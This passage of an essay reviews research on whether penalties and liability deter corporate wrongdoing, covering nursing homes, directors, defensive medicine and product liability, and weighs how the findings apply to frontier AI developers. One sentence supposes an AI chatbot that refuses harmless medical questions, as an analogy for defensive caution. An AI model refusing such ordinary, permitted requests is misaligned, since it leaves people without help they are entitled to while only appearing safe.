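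Of the 25 averages in the review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and about one would have appeared so by chance. Studies without experiments or statistical controls tended to find stronger deterrence, so better research might find less. The results may also understate deterrence, because regulators often punish the worst companies most, which can make penalties look useless or harmful when researchers compare companies at a single point in time.

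Simpson and colleagues found that heavier punishment for financial offences was associated with less offending by companies but more by individuals. They treat this only as a hint that punishing the company works better, and the result for individuals disappeared when they used a different type of comparison.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) narrowed the evidence to 80 results from 58 studies. Combined measures again reduced offending by both individuals and companies, and no other approach did so consistently. The researchers suggest that companies break the law for different reasons, so a single remedy will fail with many of them. For example, an inspector's advice may be enough for a manager who misunderstood a rule, but one who broke it for profit needs to fear a penalty.

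That explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it by adding one measure at a time. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which assesses such reviews, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review and low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' later one. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) published a protocol for updating the review, and an update would be useful because so much of the evidence is old.

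### What nursing home managers feared

A penalty can deter managers only if they expect it. Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991) draws on interviews with the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes. The government had introduced 31 standards of care after inspectors and reporters found residents undernourished or lying for hours in soaked sheets.

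The researchers asked each executive how likely the government was to discover that a home was breaching six standards, how likely each penalty then was, and how much it would hurt. Their basic measure of deterrence multiplied the three answers:

expected punishment = chance of detection × chance of punishment × severity

The study compared executives' answers with inspectors' ratings of their homes. The setting favoured deterrence because the homes averaged about 40 employees and 76% of the executives said they had the final say on most important decisions.

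On average, the executives put the chance of detection at 76% and the chance of then losing all federal funding at 42%. The researchers thought these figures unrealistically high. Executives who expected worse punishment did not run more compliant homes. Only the expected chance of detection helped predict compliance, and its effect was partial. Owners did not respond more strongly than employed managers, nor did for-profit homes respond more strongly than charities. The results changed little when the calculation used a prison sentence for the home's proprietor instead of a $2,000 fine.

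The executives gave their answers after an inspection, which could have influenced what they said about detection. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, used data from more than one period and again found partial support for the effect of detection. The results of the two studies suggest that a government gains more by finding violations than by raising the maximum sentence. They don't show that penalties are useless, because nearly all the executives may already have feared penalties enough that differences in fear would explain little about who complied.

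### Directors who leave and doctors who order more tests

Personal liability can also discourage people from taking senior roles. In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (2021), Naaraayanan and Nielsen examined boards in India after the country increased directors' liability for corporate misconduct. They found that the change deterred people from serving as independent directors, especially at companies with a high risk of lawsuits or regulatory trouble, whose boards most need outsiders. This is stronger evidence than the stories of British bankers who turned down senior posts in 2016, though Indian directors may have had weaker insurance than American ones.

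People who stay in jobs that carry liability may protect themselves instead of the public. Some doctors, for example, practise defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid being sued. Kessler and McClellan, in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease in states that had changed their malpractice laws. Where reforms directly reduced doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. Much of the earlier caution had therefore benefited patients very little. The study covers only one group of patients, and its measures would miss some harms.

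An AI company might similarly release a chatbot that refuses harmless medical questions, or write a long safety report that nobody uses. Either would create a record of caution without making a dangerous model safer.

The evidence on innovation is more mixed. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation by American manufacturers, but very high costs were associated with less. Very high costs may lead a company to abandon a product instead of making it safer. The manufacturers differed in many ways besides their liability, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison before and after a legal change.

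*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines what happened after American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits, although implants were a small part of their sales. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own innovation did not. The closest parallel in AI is a supplier of data or computing power that earns little from a risky use and withdraws from it. The parallel is weaker for a frontier developer, which cannot easily abandon its main product.

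### Which findings apply to frontier developers

Akey and Appel could compare regions because factories have fixed locations. A frontier developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so a new state law may change its conduct in every state at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. There are also only a few such developers, so if one doubled its testing after a lawsuit, researchers would struggle to separate the lawsuit's effect from that of a new model or a competitor's accident.

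The finding about detection probably applies best to AI. A regulator could inspect every frontier developer, which it could never do with thousands of factories, and each company would quickly hear if a competitor had been caught. But the Australian inspectors averaged six and a half hours in a home and could see most of what mattered. An AI model's dangerous abilities are much harder to find, so frequent inspections would deter little unless inspectors could run their own tests.

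Founders and early employees of AI companies often hold shares or options that could become extremely valuable, so they might respond to weaker liability as the executives with the most option-like pay did after *Bestfoods*. Raising liability would not necessarily have an equally strong opposite effect, because a fine that matters to a factory may be trivial compared with the profits from a leading AI model.

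In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, Schumacher, who studies American nursing homes, says fines below half a percent of annual patient revenue may not deter violations. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that would be $200 million, or 200 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's frontier AI law. He considers the right size of fine an open question even for nursing homes.

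None of these studies measured the prevention of rare disasters. Factories produce waste every year and inspectors rate nursing homes regularly, but there is no data on a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers would have to measure precautions instead, such as how long a company tests a model before release or how often a person reads the alerts from its test environment. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of these figures if the state makes companies record them in the same way.
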